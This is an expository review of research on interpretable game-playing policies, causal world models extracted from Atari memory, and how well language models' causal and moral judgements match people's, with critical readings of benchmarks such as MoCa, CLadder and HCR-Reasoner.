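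A person can follow a rule without understanding it. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a decision tree to copy an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, using 16 numbers from a neural network as inputs. In one decision, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, and feature 11 is at most 20.08. This takes three checks, the same as NEXUS's average. The researchers asked 50 people to trace such decisions. A participant could get every answer right without learning whether the agent was chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost, because nobody knows what the features mean. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

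Decision trees can also be too large for people to understand reliably, even when their features have meaning. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) observe that trees extracted from networks often have this problem, and they study how to shorten the trees after extraction.

### Measuring readability without human readers

Kohler and colleagues measure decision time and code size, both of which would include the neural skills as well as the rules. They say their method should also work for combinations of rules and networks. Applied to NEXUS, it would turn the rules into a few lines of code and the skills into thousands of multiplications.

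Their results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. Trees were more readable than neural networks when measured by decision time, but networks could be more readable when measured by size. Unless the researchers first rewrote the policies in plain code, policies of the same type got almost the same values even when one had many more parameters than another. None of the small policies they tested could solve Seaquest, whose object list has 180 numbers. This supports the view behind NEXUS that a short policy cannot easily handle every move in such a game, but it does not make the networks easier to understand.

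*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses GPT-4 in place of a human reader to measure how interpretable a program is. One copy of GPT-4 explains the program in ordinary English, without programming jargon. A second copy, which sees only the explanation, tries to rebuild the program. The score is how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original, taking the best of five attempts.

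Working from explanations, GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary programs for tasks such as computing factorials, but none of ten deliberately unreadable programs for the same tasks. This is an easy test, since the word "factorial" alone is enough to write the program. In a harder test with 20 computer-written policies for a strategy game, the rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals in 94.5% of situations. Agreement fell to 86.6% when the researchers added 10 useless lines to each original, and to 73.2% with 23 useless lines. A different policy picked at random from the same set agreed with the original about as often as that, so by this measure the explanations of the policies with 23 useless lines contained almost no information specific to each policy.

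Bashir and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may know more about a game than the people who will read the policy, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. Their score would probably be high for NEXUS's four rules, but it would be of little use for the neural skills, because the only way to convey a network exactly is to list its weights, and they instruct GPT-4 not to explain a program line by line.

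*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points to another weakness: a language model standing in for the reader can make predictions without relying on the explanation. Bashir and colleagues partly checked for this by having GPT-4 write policies from a description of the game map alone. These policies had the same result as the originals (win, draw or loss) in 42% of matches, compared with 84% when GPT-4 had the explanations. Seaquest would need a stricter check, because anyone who knows the game can guess that a submarine should surface when its oxygen is low. One could reverse a rule, so that the agent surfaces when its oxygen is high, and see whether the language model's predictions change accordingly.

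## A causal model of a game, labelled by a language model

The Pong tree could not show why the opponent's paddle stays level with the ball. A *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change, could supply the reason. It is *causal* if its predictions stay correct when somebody intervenes to change part of the situation. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes COMET (Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool), which tries to recover such a model from a game's memory and then asks a language model what the recovered quantities mean. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses the same name for an unrelated planning method.

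### From memory cells to equations

An Atari game keeps its state in 128 memory cells, each holding a small number. COMET needs a recording of the game that includes the contents of every cell at every frame, and a list of the objects on the screen. For Pong and Freeway, each recording was one game of about 8,000 steps played by a person.

COMET finds its equations by *symbolic regression*, which searches for both the form of an equation and the numbers in it. The search tries combinations of variables, constants and operations, and favours short formulas that fit the data well. Ordinary regression fits only the numbers, in a form chosen beforehand, such as a straight line.

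The first search links the screen to the memory. In the paper's example, it finds that the ball's height depends on one cell, sᵢ:

Ball.y = sᵢ − 14.

If the cell holds 100, the ball is at height 86. The second search looks for what changes that cell from one frame to the next, and finds another cell, sⱼ:

sᵢ ← sᵢ + sⱼ.

If sⱼ is 2, then sᵢ goes from 100 to 102 and the ball from 86 to 88. COMET then looks for the equation that updates sⱼ, and continues until no equation brings in a new cell. It also looks for the conditions under which an update happens. In Freeway, it correctly found that counters in memory make two of the slower cars move only every third and every fourth frame.

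The resulting equations are hard to read because they refer to cells by number. Dillies and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o the equations that connect sⱼ to the ball's height and asked what sⱼ means. GPT-4o correctly identified it as the ball's vertical velocity. This was an easy case, since a number added to a position at every step is a velocity. The researchers do not report how many of GPT-4o's other labels were right.

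### Two wrong equations

Most of the equations they discuss were correct, but each game had one error.

In Pong, cell 56 holds the ball's vertical speed. COMET also used this cell to explain the motion of a paddle. (The paper calls it the player's paddle, but its explanation fits only the opponent's.) Because the opponent chases the ball, its paddle and the ball have the same vertical speed in the vast majority of frames. The agents' shortcut relies on this same correlation, and COMET was supposed to expose such shortcuts. The real rule depends on positions. If the ball is below the paddle, the paddle moves down. That rule is longer than "move at the ball's speed", so symbolic regression selected the shorter, incorrect one.

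In Freeway, COMET used cell 22 in its equations for the cars. This cell holds −1 during the game and changes to 0 only when it ends, which is also when the cars stop. The equations therefore predict the cars correctly. But overwriting cell 22 did not change the cars' speed, so the cell does not cause their movement. COMET had apparently used it as a convenient source of the number −1.

A longer recording might have corrected the Pong equation, because it would contain more frames in which the two speeds differ. It would not have helped in Freeway, where cell 22 matches the cars' behaviour in every frame of ordinary play.

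GPT-4o's labels would not reveal these errors either. "Vertical speed of the ball" is the right name for cell 56, but the equation that uses the cell to move the paddle is still wrong.

### Testing a cause by changing it

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves everything else to run as before. The usual notation is do(X = x). Suppose the ball in Pong is well below the opponent's paddle, and somebody sets cell 56 to zero. The paddle will stop if it copies the ball's speed, but keep moving down if it chases the ball's position. A few frames are enough to tell which rule it follows.

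To fix the Pong error, Dillies and colleagues propose either letting COMET carry out interventions or asking a language model to choose the most sensible equation. They have not tested the language model option, and they have intervened only by hand, overwriting cells to check the finished models. This is how they learned that cell 22 has no effect on the cars. When they set the ball's horizontal speed to zero, the ball moved vertically, as it should. For the Freeway error, they also suggest a simpler fix, a penalty for using a variable where a constant would do.

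A language model would probably choose the right rule for Pong, because people have often written that the computer's paddle follows the ball. In an obscure game, or a version of Pong with a modified opponent, this general knowledge could lead it to the wrong rule, and only an intervention would show the mistake. The two remedies can also work together. In experiments in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), a small language model proposed actions, and a separate rule added a cause to memory only if the observed effects supported it. The benefit came from this separate rule, not from treating the language model's explanations as facts about causes.

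Like SCoBots, COMET depends on access to the game's memory. Dillies and colleagues defend this by saying that most agents train in simulators, at least at first, and that an exact model of a simulator gives other methods a target. They also expect causal models to keep agents away from shortcuts, but this is untested because no agent in their paper uses a causal model.

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people write the rules for how the world changes, and a neural network learns only to recognise things such as walls and doors in images. If a door starts to open and close by itself, someone can replace the rule for doors without retraining the network. But this approach requires complete rules from the start, whereas COMET is meant to discover them.

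### The "causal parrots" argument

Asking a language model to choose between causal equations makes sense only if its answers match real causes. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models merely repeat causal facts from their training text. A scientist can work out that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places, while a language model can give the same answer because it appears in Wikipedia. The model will repeat false statements from other texts in the same way.

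Their argument starts from a theorem about data. Observations alone, without causal assumptions, generally cannot determine what an intervention would do. Their example is a real correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head, which national wealth might explain. In a simplified version, three fair coins E₁, E₂ and E₃ determine everything, and E₃ stands for wealth:

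- chocolate consumption is high if E₁ and E₃ are both heads;
- the number of laureates is high if E₂ and E₃ are both heads.

The probability that a country has many laureates is 1/4. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, it is 1/2, because all of them are wealthy. But if a government made its people eat more chocolate, the probability would stay at 1/4. Someone with only the figures for chocolate and laureates could not rule out that chocolate causes prizes, in which case making people eat more of it might raise the probability to 1/2.

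A set of equations like this, with its random inputs, is a *structural causal model*. Zečević and colleagues define a second model as *meta* to the first if observing the second is enough to answer questions about interventions in the first. Their example has a single variable, whose value is the diagram

chocolate ← wealth → laureates.

Anyone who sees this diagram knows that chocolate has no effect on laureates, and can answer 1/4 without an experiment. Text can convey this too. A sentence saying that wealth explains the correlation is ordinary data to a language model, but it states the result of somebody else's causal reasoning.

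Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. Proving this would require identifying the meta model behind the text, showing that the causal facts were the best answers for training, and showing that language models give those answers. They consider the first two steps close to impossible and tested only the third.

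They gave GPT-3, Luminous and OPT 20 questions about causal chains, such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" The models got 45%, 50% and 20% right, though answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. After a few worked examples, GPT-3 got them all right. On 36 questions about everyday physics, the three models scored 61%, 11% and 19%. GPT-4, tested later, scored 100% on the chains and 92% on the physics, but it may have seen the questions in training. The researchers also asked which variables cause which in six small systems with known causal diagrams. The answers were unreliable, and GPT-3's changed considerably with the wording.

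These failures show that the early models were poor at causal questions, but they are weak evidence that the correct answers were recitation. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about causal chains of invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong", whose effects no text describes, without worked examples. GPT-4 may have learned the pattern of such arguments from text, but a pattern that works for new cases is more than a stored fact.

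### Replies and newer models

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) argues that a system trained only on existing data can learn from more than observations, because text includes reports of experiments and explanations of their results. In its tests, agents that had only imitated an expert's experiments learned how to experiment on causal structures they had never encountered. Language models might therefore learn methods as well as facts from text.

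Another reply accepts much of the parrot account but draws a more favourable conclusion. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could often say which of two variables causes the other. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) attributes this to regularities in scientific writing, which track real causes because the writers understood them. That would be good enough for many uses. Zečević and colleagues object that the answers for the 108 pairs in the main test set are partly educated guesses. One pair is the week of measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk, and a correct answer there is little evidence of causal understanding.

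If models only recited, they should do better on causal statements from their training data. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared statements that models had and had not seen, and found no benefit from exposure. The results do not show whether the models failed to learn the statements or failed to recall them.

Much of the recent evidence comes from CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions from causal diagrams and probabilities. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced words such as "smoking" in test questions with placeholders such as X₁. The average accuracy of nine large open-weight models fell from 64% to 57% on CLadder's questions about interventions, and from 92% to 62% on CRASS, a multiple-choice test about what would have happened in everyday situations. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell less on both.

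The larger drop is less informative, because nobody can answer a question about dropping a glass on a stone floor once "glass" and "floor" have been replaced. The replacement also garbled some CLadder questions. One published example reads, "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?"

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn et al., 2026) tested newer models on CLadder. GPT-5.5 scored 95% when it reasoned before answering. But a random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees, scored 87% after training on thousands of labelled questions, using superficial features such as question length and whether the first probability was larger than the second. Shallow patterns are therefore enough for a high score, though this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 relied on them.

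Their tests with missing information are more informative. When they removed the background and the causal diagram from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Everyday knowledge about the variables could explain part of this margin, as one would expect from the parrot argument. Part of the margin may also be legitimate, because with some diagrams the answer can be worked out without any numbers.

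On CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names, every GPT model scored about 50%, which is chance, while the random forest scored 79%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that skill at CLadder does not carry over. Oddly, though, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, so the format of the test may partly explain the low scores.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on open-ended questions about how events would have unfolded differently. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were still far from perfect. All six models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable. *CausaLab* (2026) proposes a test closer to COMET's problem. In this test, an agent has to discover a hidden causal model with a limited number of experiments, so memorised facts would be little help.

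### When a causal model helps an agent

A language model that acts as an agent may benefit from a causal model even if it could not have built one. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027; released in October 2026 ahead of a conference) studied agents that work with several connected systems, such as those for a shop's payments and shipping.

Suppose that staff usually update the payment only on orders already cleared for shipping. In the records, shipments follow payment updates. An agent that learns this sequence may expect an uncleared order to ship once it updates the payment, and it will be wrong. Song and Cai show that more records of the same kind cannot remove this error. In a simple linear case, the extra squared error is at least

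γ²d²,

where γ is the strength of the hidden cause (here, clearance) and d measures how far its average shifts between the records and the agent's own intervention. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the squared error of a model trained on sequences from 0.04 to 16.3. A model with the true causal diagram stayed at about 0.04. In another simulation, the causal model's advantage fell by about half when the recorded actions became a good indicator of the hidden cause.

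CausalCompose records what changes after each action and keeps a link between two parts if the same response follows repeatedly. It uses these links to predict an action's effects, and can send the action back for revision if a prerequisite is missing. If the relevant action occurs with probability q in each trial, and the system detects its effect with probability r, the chance of missing a real link after N trials is (1 − qr)ᴺ. With q = 0.5, r = 0.8 and ten trials, this chance is 0.6%.

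This guarantee does not cover false links. The rule in the proof accepts a link after a single match, so running more trials also makes it more likely that a coincidence will be accepted as a link. Both of COMET's errors were false links.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed with different kinds of world model. Retail and Airline are customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench, and ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text.

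| World model | Retail | Airline | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 18.2 | 41.8 |
| Learned from sequences | 33.3 | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| Causal, without interventions | 23.8 | 13.7 | – |
| True causal diagram | 52.4 | 23.8 | 42.5 |
| CausalCompose | 54.9 | 39.1 | 49.6 |

A causal model without interventions was worse than no world model. Even the true diagram did not always help much. In ALFWorld, the agent completed only one more of the 134 tasks with it than with no world model, and in Airline, the agent did worse with it than with the model learned from sequences. Song and Cai conclude that the agent must be able to use the causal information when it decides. When they highlighted the current goal in the prompt, success on τ-bench with the same true diagram rose from 45% to 75%.

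That result also makes the gains harder to attribute, because Song and Cai do not report what highlighting the goal does for an agent without a causal model. CausalCompose also adds checks on actions as well as causal links. The samples may be small too, since most of the retail scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests as few as 21 tasks. Song and Cai describe the comparisons as diagnostic rather than as precise rankings.

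*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on success rates alone. In the first version of that study, the causal model learned a diagram with no links in every run. The task tested only whether a model could predict that a variable set to a value takes that value, and a rival neural network failed because the unsafe values were outside its training range.

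## Language-model judgements of cause and permissibility compared with people's

Dillies and colleagues could overwrite a memory cell in Freeway to test whether it moved the cars. No such experiment can settle whether an office worker who noticed an unoiled machine and left it alone caused it to break down. People can agree about what would have happened if the worker had oiled the machine and still disagree about whether to call the omission a cause. Researchers who ask language models such questions therefore usually compare the models' answers with people's.

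### What changes people's answers

Psychologists have long studied these judgements with short stories, changing one or two details at a time. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collects 206 such stories from 24 papers. In 144, the question is whether someone or something caused an outcome, and in the other 62 it is whether an action is morally permissible. For each story, 25 people in the United States and Britain answered yes or no.

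In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is riding it when Billy climbs on, against the rules, and the horse breaks. It took the weight of both children to break the horse, but people tend to say that Billy caused it. People generally prefer to name an abnormal event as the cause, whether it violated a *prescriptive* norm (a rule) or a *statistical* norm (what usually happens). They are also more likely to name an action than an *omission* (a failure to act), and they judge people who knew what would follow more harshly than people who did not. They tend to pick later events over earlier ones, unless an earlier event determined the rest.

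The moral stories vary other factors, such as whether harm is a *means*, which the good outcome depends on, or a *side effect*. People generally find side effects more acceptable. They are also more lenient if the harm would have happened anyway, and less lenient if somebody uses personal force, such as a push.

To measure how much a factor matters, Nie and colleagues compared the stories that have some attribute with the stories that have its opposite:

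Δ = (average answer with the attribute) − (average answer with its opposite),

where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. If 60% of answers are yes when the event was abnormal and 35% when it was normal, Δ is 0.25. That is about the effect of abnormality they found in people. The formula isolates one factor only if the others are balanced between the two groups of stories. Since the stories came from many separate experiments, they may not be, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their selection could have biased the estimates.

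### How far GPT-4 agreed with people

Nie and colleagues labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the label on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. It had the highest agreement of the models they tested, which are all now several generations old.

As a baseline, a program that always gave the most common label would have matched 35% of the causal labels and 47% of the moral ones. GPT-4 therefore did worse on the moral stories than a program that always answers "ambiguous". The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4 because a model that always answers yes or no cannot match more than 68% of the causal labels or 53% of the moral ones, although GPT-4 was allowed to answer "not sure".

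A clearer comparison leaves out the ambiguous stories. It pairs a story to which most people said yes with one to which most said no, and counts how often the model's answer leans more towards yes on the first, with ties counting as half. GPT-4 scored 61% on causal stories and 74% on moral ones, where guessing gives 50%. So it tracked clear moral majorities moderately well and clear causal majorities only slightly.

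The models also weighed the factors differently from people. People were more likely to blame an event on a broken rule than on an unusual occurrence, as was GPT-4, but two related OpenAI models showed the opposite tendency. People judged a harmful action more acceptable if the person acting also benefited, while GPT-4 judged it more acceptable if only others benefited. No model clearly distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Nie and colleagues suggest that we may want a model to favour other people's interests more than people do, and they leave open whether agreement with people is the right goal.

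Nie and colleagues examined ten of GPT-4's disagreements with people in each set of stories and found that none of its explanations contradicted the facts, so these disagreements did not come from misreading. An older model, text-curie-001, contradicted the facts in eight out of ten causal cases.

Delphi, an earlier neural network, did worse, matching only 22.6% of the moral labels. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it in 2021 on a large collection of people's ethical judgements, mostly about everyday situations. The low score may be partly due to how Nie and colleagues converted Delphi's answers. Delphi sorts actions into good, bad and discretionary, and they counted "bad" as "not permissible", although somebody might reasonably call it bad but permissible to sacrifice one person to save five.

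### One factor at a time

A more controlled study, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), found closer agreement on some of the same factors. It used GPT-4 to write dilemmas from causal diagrams. Each dilemma has eight versions, which differ in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable, and whether somebody causes it or fails to prevent it. In one dilemma, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but residents would lose a space they love during the work. In the versions where this harm is unavoidable, the city would have closed the park anyway.

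For ten of these dilemmas, 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated how permissible the action was. People and both models gave lower ratings when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. GPT-4 had not clearly responded to the distinction between means and side effects in MoCa. Comparing versions of one story may reveal an effect that a mixture of stories hides. But the generated text also makes the distinction obvious, with phrases such as "as a means to improve some of the park's facilities", and a real situation would not be labelled this way.

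The researchers expected people to judge harmful acts more harshly than omissions, but concluded there was no credible effect. Their reported estimate for people is slightly in the opposite direction.

### Tests of newer models

More recent evidence is mixed on whether newer models judge more like people. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reuses some of the MoCa stories in a test of causal understanding. Guessing scores 38% on this test. GPT-4o scored 54.0%, and two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 54.0% and 54.5%. By contrast, on a task of counting objects in a long list, GPT-4o scored 6.5% and o3-mini scored 90%. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that long reasoning helps most with formal problems. Their causal test also includes questions with a logical answer, such as whether the last drop was a necessary cause of a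 tank overflowing, so the scores do not measure only agreement with people.

Reasoning seemed to help in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which compared ratings of responsibility in a story about health. On three five-point questions, the reasoning models' averages were within 0.03 points of people's. Other models averaged lower on two of the questions, at 3.66 against 3.94 and 3.23 against 3.56. Similar averages are weaker evidence than case-by-case agreement, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

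*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models' judgements of permissibility for *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing whatever the result. In one of its 218 scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to put it down humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. Someone who thinks the deer should die would answer yes and then no, and someone who thinks it should live would answer no and then yes. Answering no to both questions means choosing inaction both times, even though the results for the deer are opposite. The table shows the share of scenarios in which five of the eight models gave each pattern of answers.

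| Model | Two noes | Two yeses | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias, but it often intervened both times and so was less consistent than Llama-3.1-70B. Lee and colleagues tested two sizes of model in three families, and in each family the larger model had less omission bias. Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering also reduced the bias on average. Asking it to answer, argue against its answer and then answer again made the bias worse, possibly because the cautious first answer shaped the later reasoning.

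The rates would be lower on ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which a panel of language models, each playing a different school of moral philosophy, disagreed. The average rate of two noes was about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample of all the scenarios they had prepared. They did not put the scenarios to people, so the results do not show whether models are more biased than people. They cite an earlier study, by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues in 2025, which found that models were more biased, but it used only 13 pairs of stories.

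This kind of test has the advantage that nobody has to decide what should happen to the deer, but it assumes that only the outcome matters. Someone who thinks interfering always needs a special reason could answer "no" to both questions without contradiction. The bias would still matter when checking an agent's actions. A model that leans towards "no" would block an action if asked whether it should go ahead, but allow the same action if asked whether to stop it.

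### A definition of cause for single events

The simplest test for a token cause is the *but-for* test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when another cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw, so the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

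The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this by holding some of the facts fixed. Let M be a structural causal model, as in the example of chocolate and Nobel laureates, and let u be the values of its outside inputs. Write ⊨ for "makes true" and ¬ for "not". The event X = x is a token cause of the outcome φ if three conditions hold:

1. Both happened: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
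2. There are some variables W, with actual values w\*, and another value x′ for X such that changing X while holding W fixed prevents the outcome: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

In the model of the bottle, Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. In fact Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not shatter, so her throw was a token cause. If we remove Billy's throw, the bottle still shatters whichever facts we hold fixed, so his throw was not one. The but-for test is the special case in which we hold no facts fixed (W is empty).

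This definition does not refer to rules or intentions. In the merry-go-round case, Suzy and Billy are both token causes, so the definition alone cannot predict that people will name Billy as the cause.

### Letting fixed rules give the verdict

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), a different group from the researchers who explained the rescue medic, combine the definition with the psychologists' findings in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*. In their system, HCR-Reasoner, a language model fills in a form about the story, and a fixed algorithm turns the form into a verdict with a reason. This design makes sense given the results of MoCa, where an early GPT-3.5 model correctly identified the causal factors in marked passages 85.5% of the time but often reached different verdicts from people.

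The language model first lists the events and records whether each one happened, in what order, and which of them the question is about. It then answers five yes-or-no questions about each possible cause: whether it was a token cause, was necessary, was sufficient, violated a norm, and was intended. An event counts as necessary if it passes the but-for test, sufficient if the outcome would have followed even if the other events had gone differently, and intended if somebody knowingly did something with a foreseeable bad result.

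The algorithm then applies these rules to the event in question:

- If it was necessary and sufficient, the answer is yes.
- If it was sufficient but not necessary, other events could have produced the outcome alone, and the answer is yes if this one came first. If they happened together, the language model compares their responsibility by norms and intentions, and the answer is yes if no other event was more responsible.
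- If it was a token cause but not sufficient, the outcome needed several events together. The answer is yes if this one violated a norm or was intended. Otherwise the language model compares their responsibility by timing, and the answer is yes only if this event comes out on top.
- In all other cases, the answer is no.

Zhang and colleagues work through the example of an unoiled machine. Janet works in maintenance and is responsible for oiling the machines. Kate works in human resources and knows how to oil them, but is not responsible for doing so. One day Janet forgets to oil a machine. Kate notices but does not oil it either, and it breaks down a few days later. Did Kate's not oiling the machine cause it to break down?

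Kate's omission was necessary, and so a token cause, because the machine would have kept running if she had oiled it. It was not sufficient, because Janet could still have oiled the machine. It violated no norm, but the form counts it as intended because Kate knew that the machine had no oil. The third rule therefore applies, and the answer is yes, because the omission was both a token cause and intended. This matches the benchmark's label. If Kate had not known that the machine had no oil, her omission would not have been intended, and the verdict would have depended on the timing comparison.

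The algorithm would also answer yes for Janet, who violated a norm, and it cannot show that one of them was more of a cause than the other. Nie and colleagues' notes on what appear to be the original experiments list average ratings of about 7.5 for one kind of omission and 3.3 or 4.8 for the other. The notes do not give the scale or make clear which rating belongs to whom, but the lower ones are presumably for the person who had no duty to act. If so, a plain yes for Kate leaves out quite a large difference in the ratings.

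### Where the rules are not fixed

One line of the published algorithm returns yes for the event with the highest order number, which is the latest one, but the paper's prose, the justification in its appendix and its template for explanations all require the earliest. In one example, Louie wins a bet if he makes either of two basketball shots. He makes a layup at the start and a three-pointer at the end, and the label gives the layup as the reason he won. In another, Sophia bakes a cake and then cookies, either of which would do for dessert, and the label is "no" for whether the party had dessert because of the cookies. The printed line would get both wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that the algorithm reproduced the label of every generated story, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version.

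The third rule's comparison of timing is a more serious weakness. The prompt tells the language model to judge responsibility by temporal order alone, but does not specify whether earlier or later events are more responsible. In one published explanation, a brother slips and knocks over a lamp, which counts as the most responsible event because it came last. In another, Zoe logs in before Alice, and Zoe's login counts as more responsible because it came first. Each reason sounds sensible alone, but together they show that the language model can apply whichever principle suits the story. Psychologists find that people favour late events in some situations and early ones in others, so a better rule would specify when each applies.

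### What the rules added

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 1,093 stories, and the answer is yes for about 54% of them. In the table, "form only" means the language model filled in the form and then gave its own verdict.

| Model | Alone | Form only | Form and algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
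| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0% | 56.1% | 67.2% |

Four people who judged a random sample of 100 stories scored between 60% and 69%, with an average of 65.8%. The last two models in the table, which reason at length before answering, did little better alone than a program that always answers yes, but gained more than 12 points with the algorithm. Filling in the form made little difference to most models' scores, so most of the benefit came from letting the algorithm make the final decision.

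Zhang and colleagues built the test in a way that favours their algorithm. They started with 133 stories labelled in earlier experiments on people and made 30 more by asking about a different event. GPT-4o then rewrote these into 930 new stories, which kept the old answers, and nobody asked a new group of people whether those answers still held. Zhang and colleagues checked 310 of the new stories themselves and found only two faulty. They also confirmed that the algorithm gives the labelled answer for every generated story when its form is filled in correctly. A language model that filled in the form perfectly would therefore score close to 100% on these stories, while one that reasoned differently, perhaps just as sensibly, would lose points.

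The older set of 141 causal questions, with labels from people, is a fairer test. On it, GPT-4 rose from 62.5% to 74.6% and GPT-4o from 54.9% to 70.5%, averaged over ten runs. The gain is therefore not limited to the new stories, although the researchers knew the older ones well and may have shaped their rules to fit them.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much a correct answer to each item on the form contributed to a correct verdict. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B showed the pattern expected if every relevant item mattered. GPT-4, which had the best score, seemed to depend heavily on the question about necessity and very little on the one about token causes. They suspect that it was using a shortcut. This pattern may not show a shortcut, however, because the algorithm itself uses necessity to decide which rule applies, and a mistake about token causation often leaves the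 verdict unchanged. This also means that the system can reach the right verdict from a wrong form, in which case the printed reason would correctly report which rule produced the verdict but would be false of the story.

### A program without a language model

Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, wrote a logic program that gives causal verdicts without a language model. It is based on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. They proved that the program is sound and complete, meaning it finds all the causes their definition implies and no others.

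In their example, two factories, one making loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicines, discharge waste into a lake that supplies a village. Either factory's discharge is enough to make the water untreatable. If the loudspeaker factory starts production a few hours earlier, it alone is the cause. If both start together, both are causes. HCR-Reasoner would give the same answer in the first case. In the second, it would use the language model to judge which factory was more responsible. If only one had permission to discharge waste, HCR-Reasoner might identify only the other as a cause.

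Sarmiento and colleagues deliberately separate cause from permissibility. Their definition of cause is independent of policy, and a separate part of their framework applies moral rules to the result. Someone who disagrees with a verdict can therefore see whether they dispute what happened or what the rules should be. However, a person must first describe the situation in a formal language, with discrete time and no chance events. The program's conclusions are provably correct for that description, but the proof does not cover whether the description matches the real situation.

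Unlike Sarmiento and colleagues' program, HCR-Reasoner can read ordinary text, but its language model decides whether something is a token cause by answering a question in English, without building a causal model or checking the conditions of the definition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs a more formal component. If a language model instead translated the story for a program like Sarmiento and colleagues', a reader could at least check the language model's assumptions.

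### When people disagree with one another

Agreement with people is a poor measure when people are divided. In MoCa, 75 of the 206 stories had no clear majority. Each label is also noisy because it comes from only 25 people. If the population were evenly split on a story, a sample of 25 would still produce a "yes" or "no" label about 23% of the time.

The older set of causal questions has no "ambiguous" label, so a vote of 51 to 49 counts the same as a unanimous one. If a share p of people say yes, a randomly chosen person agrees with the majority with probability

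max(p, 1 − p),

which is 51% for the closest votes. This explains why the average person scored only 69.6% on that set, even though the labels came from people. When Zhang and colleagues report that every model with HCR-Reasoner beat the human average, they have shown that it predicts the majority better than a typical person does. A program could do that perfectly without being any better than people at working out causes.

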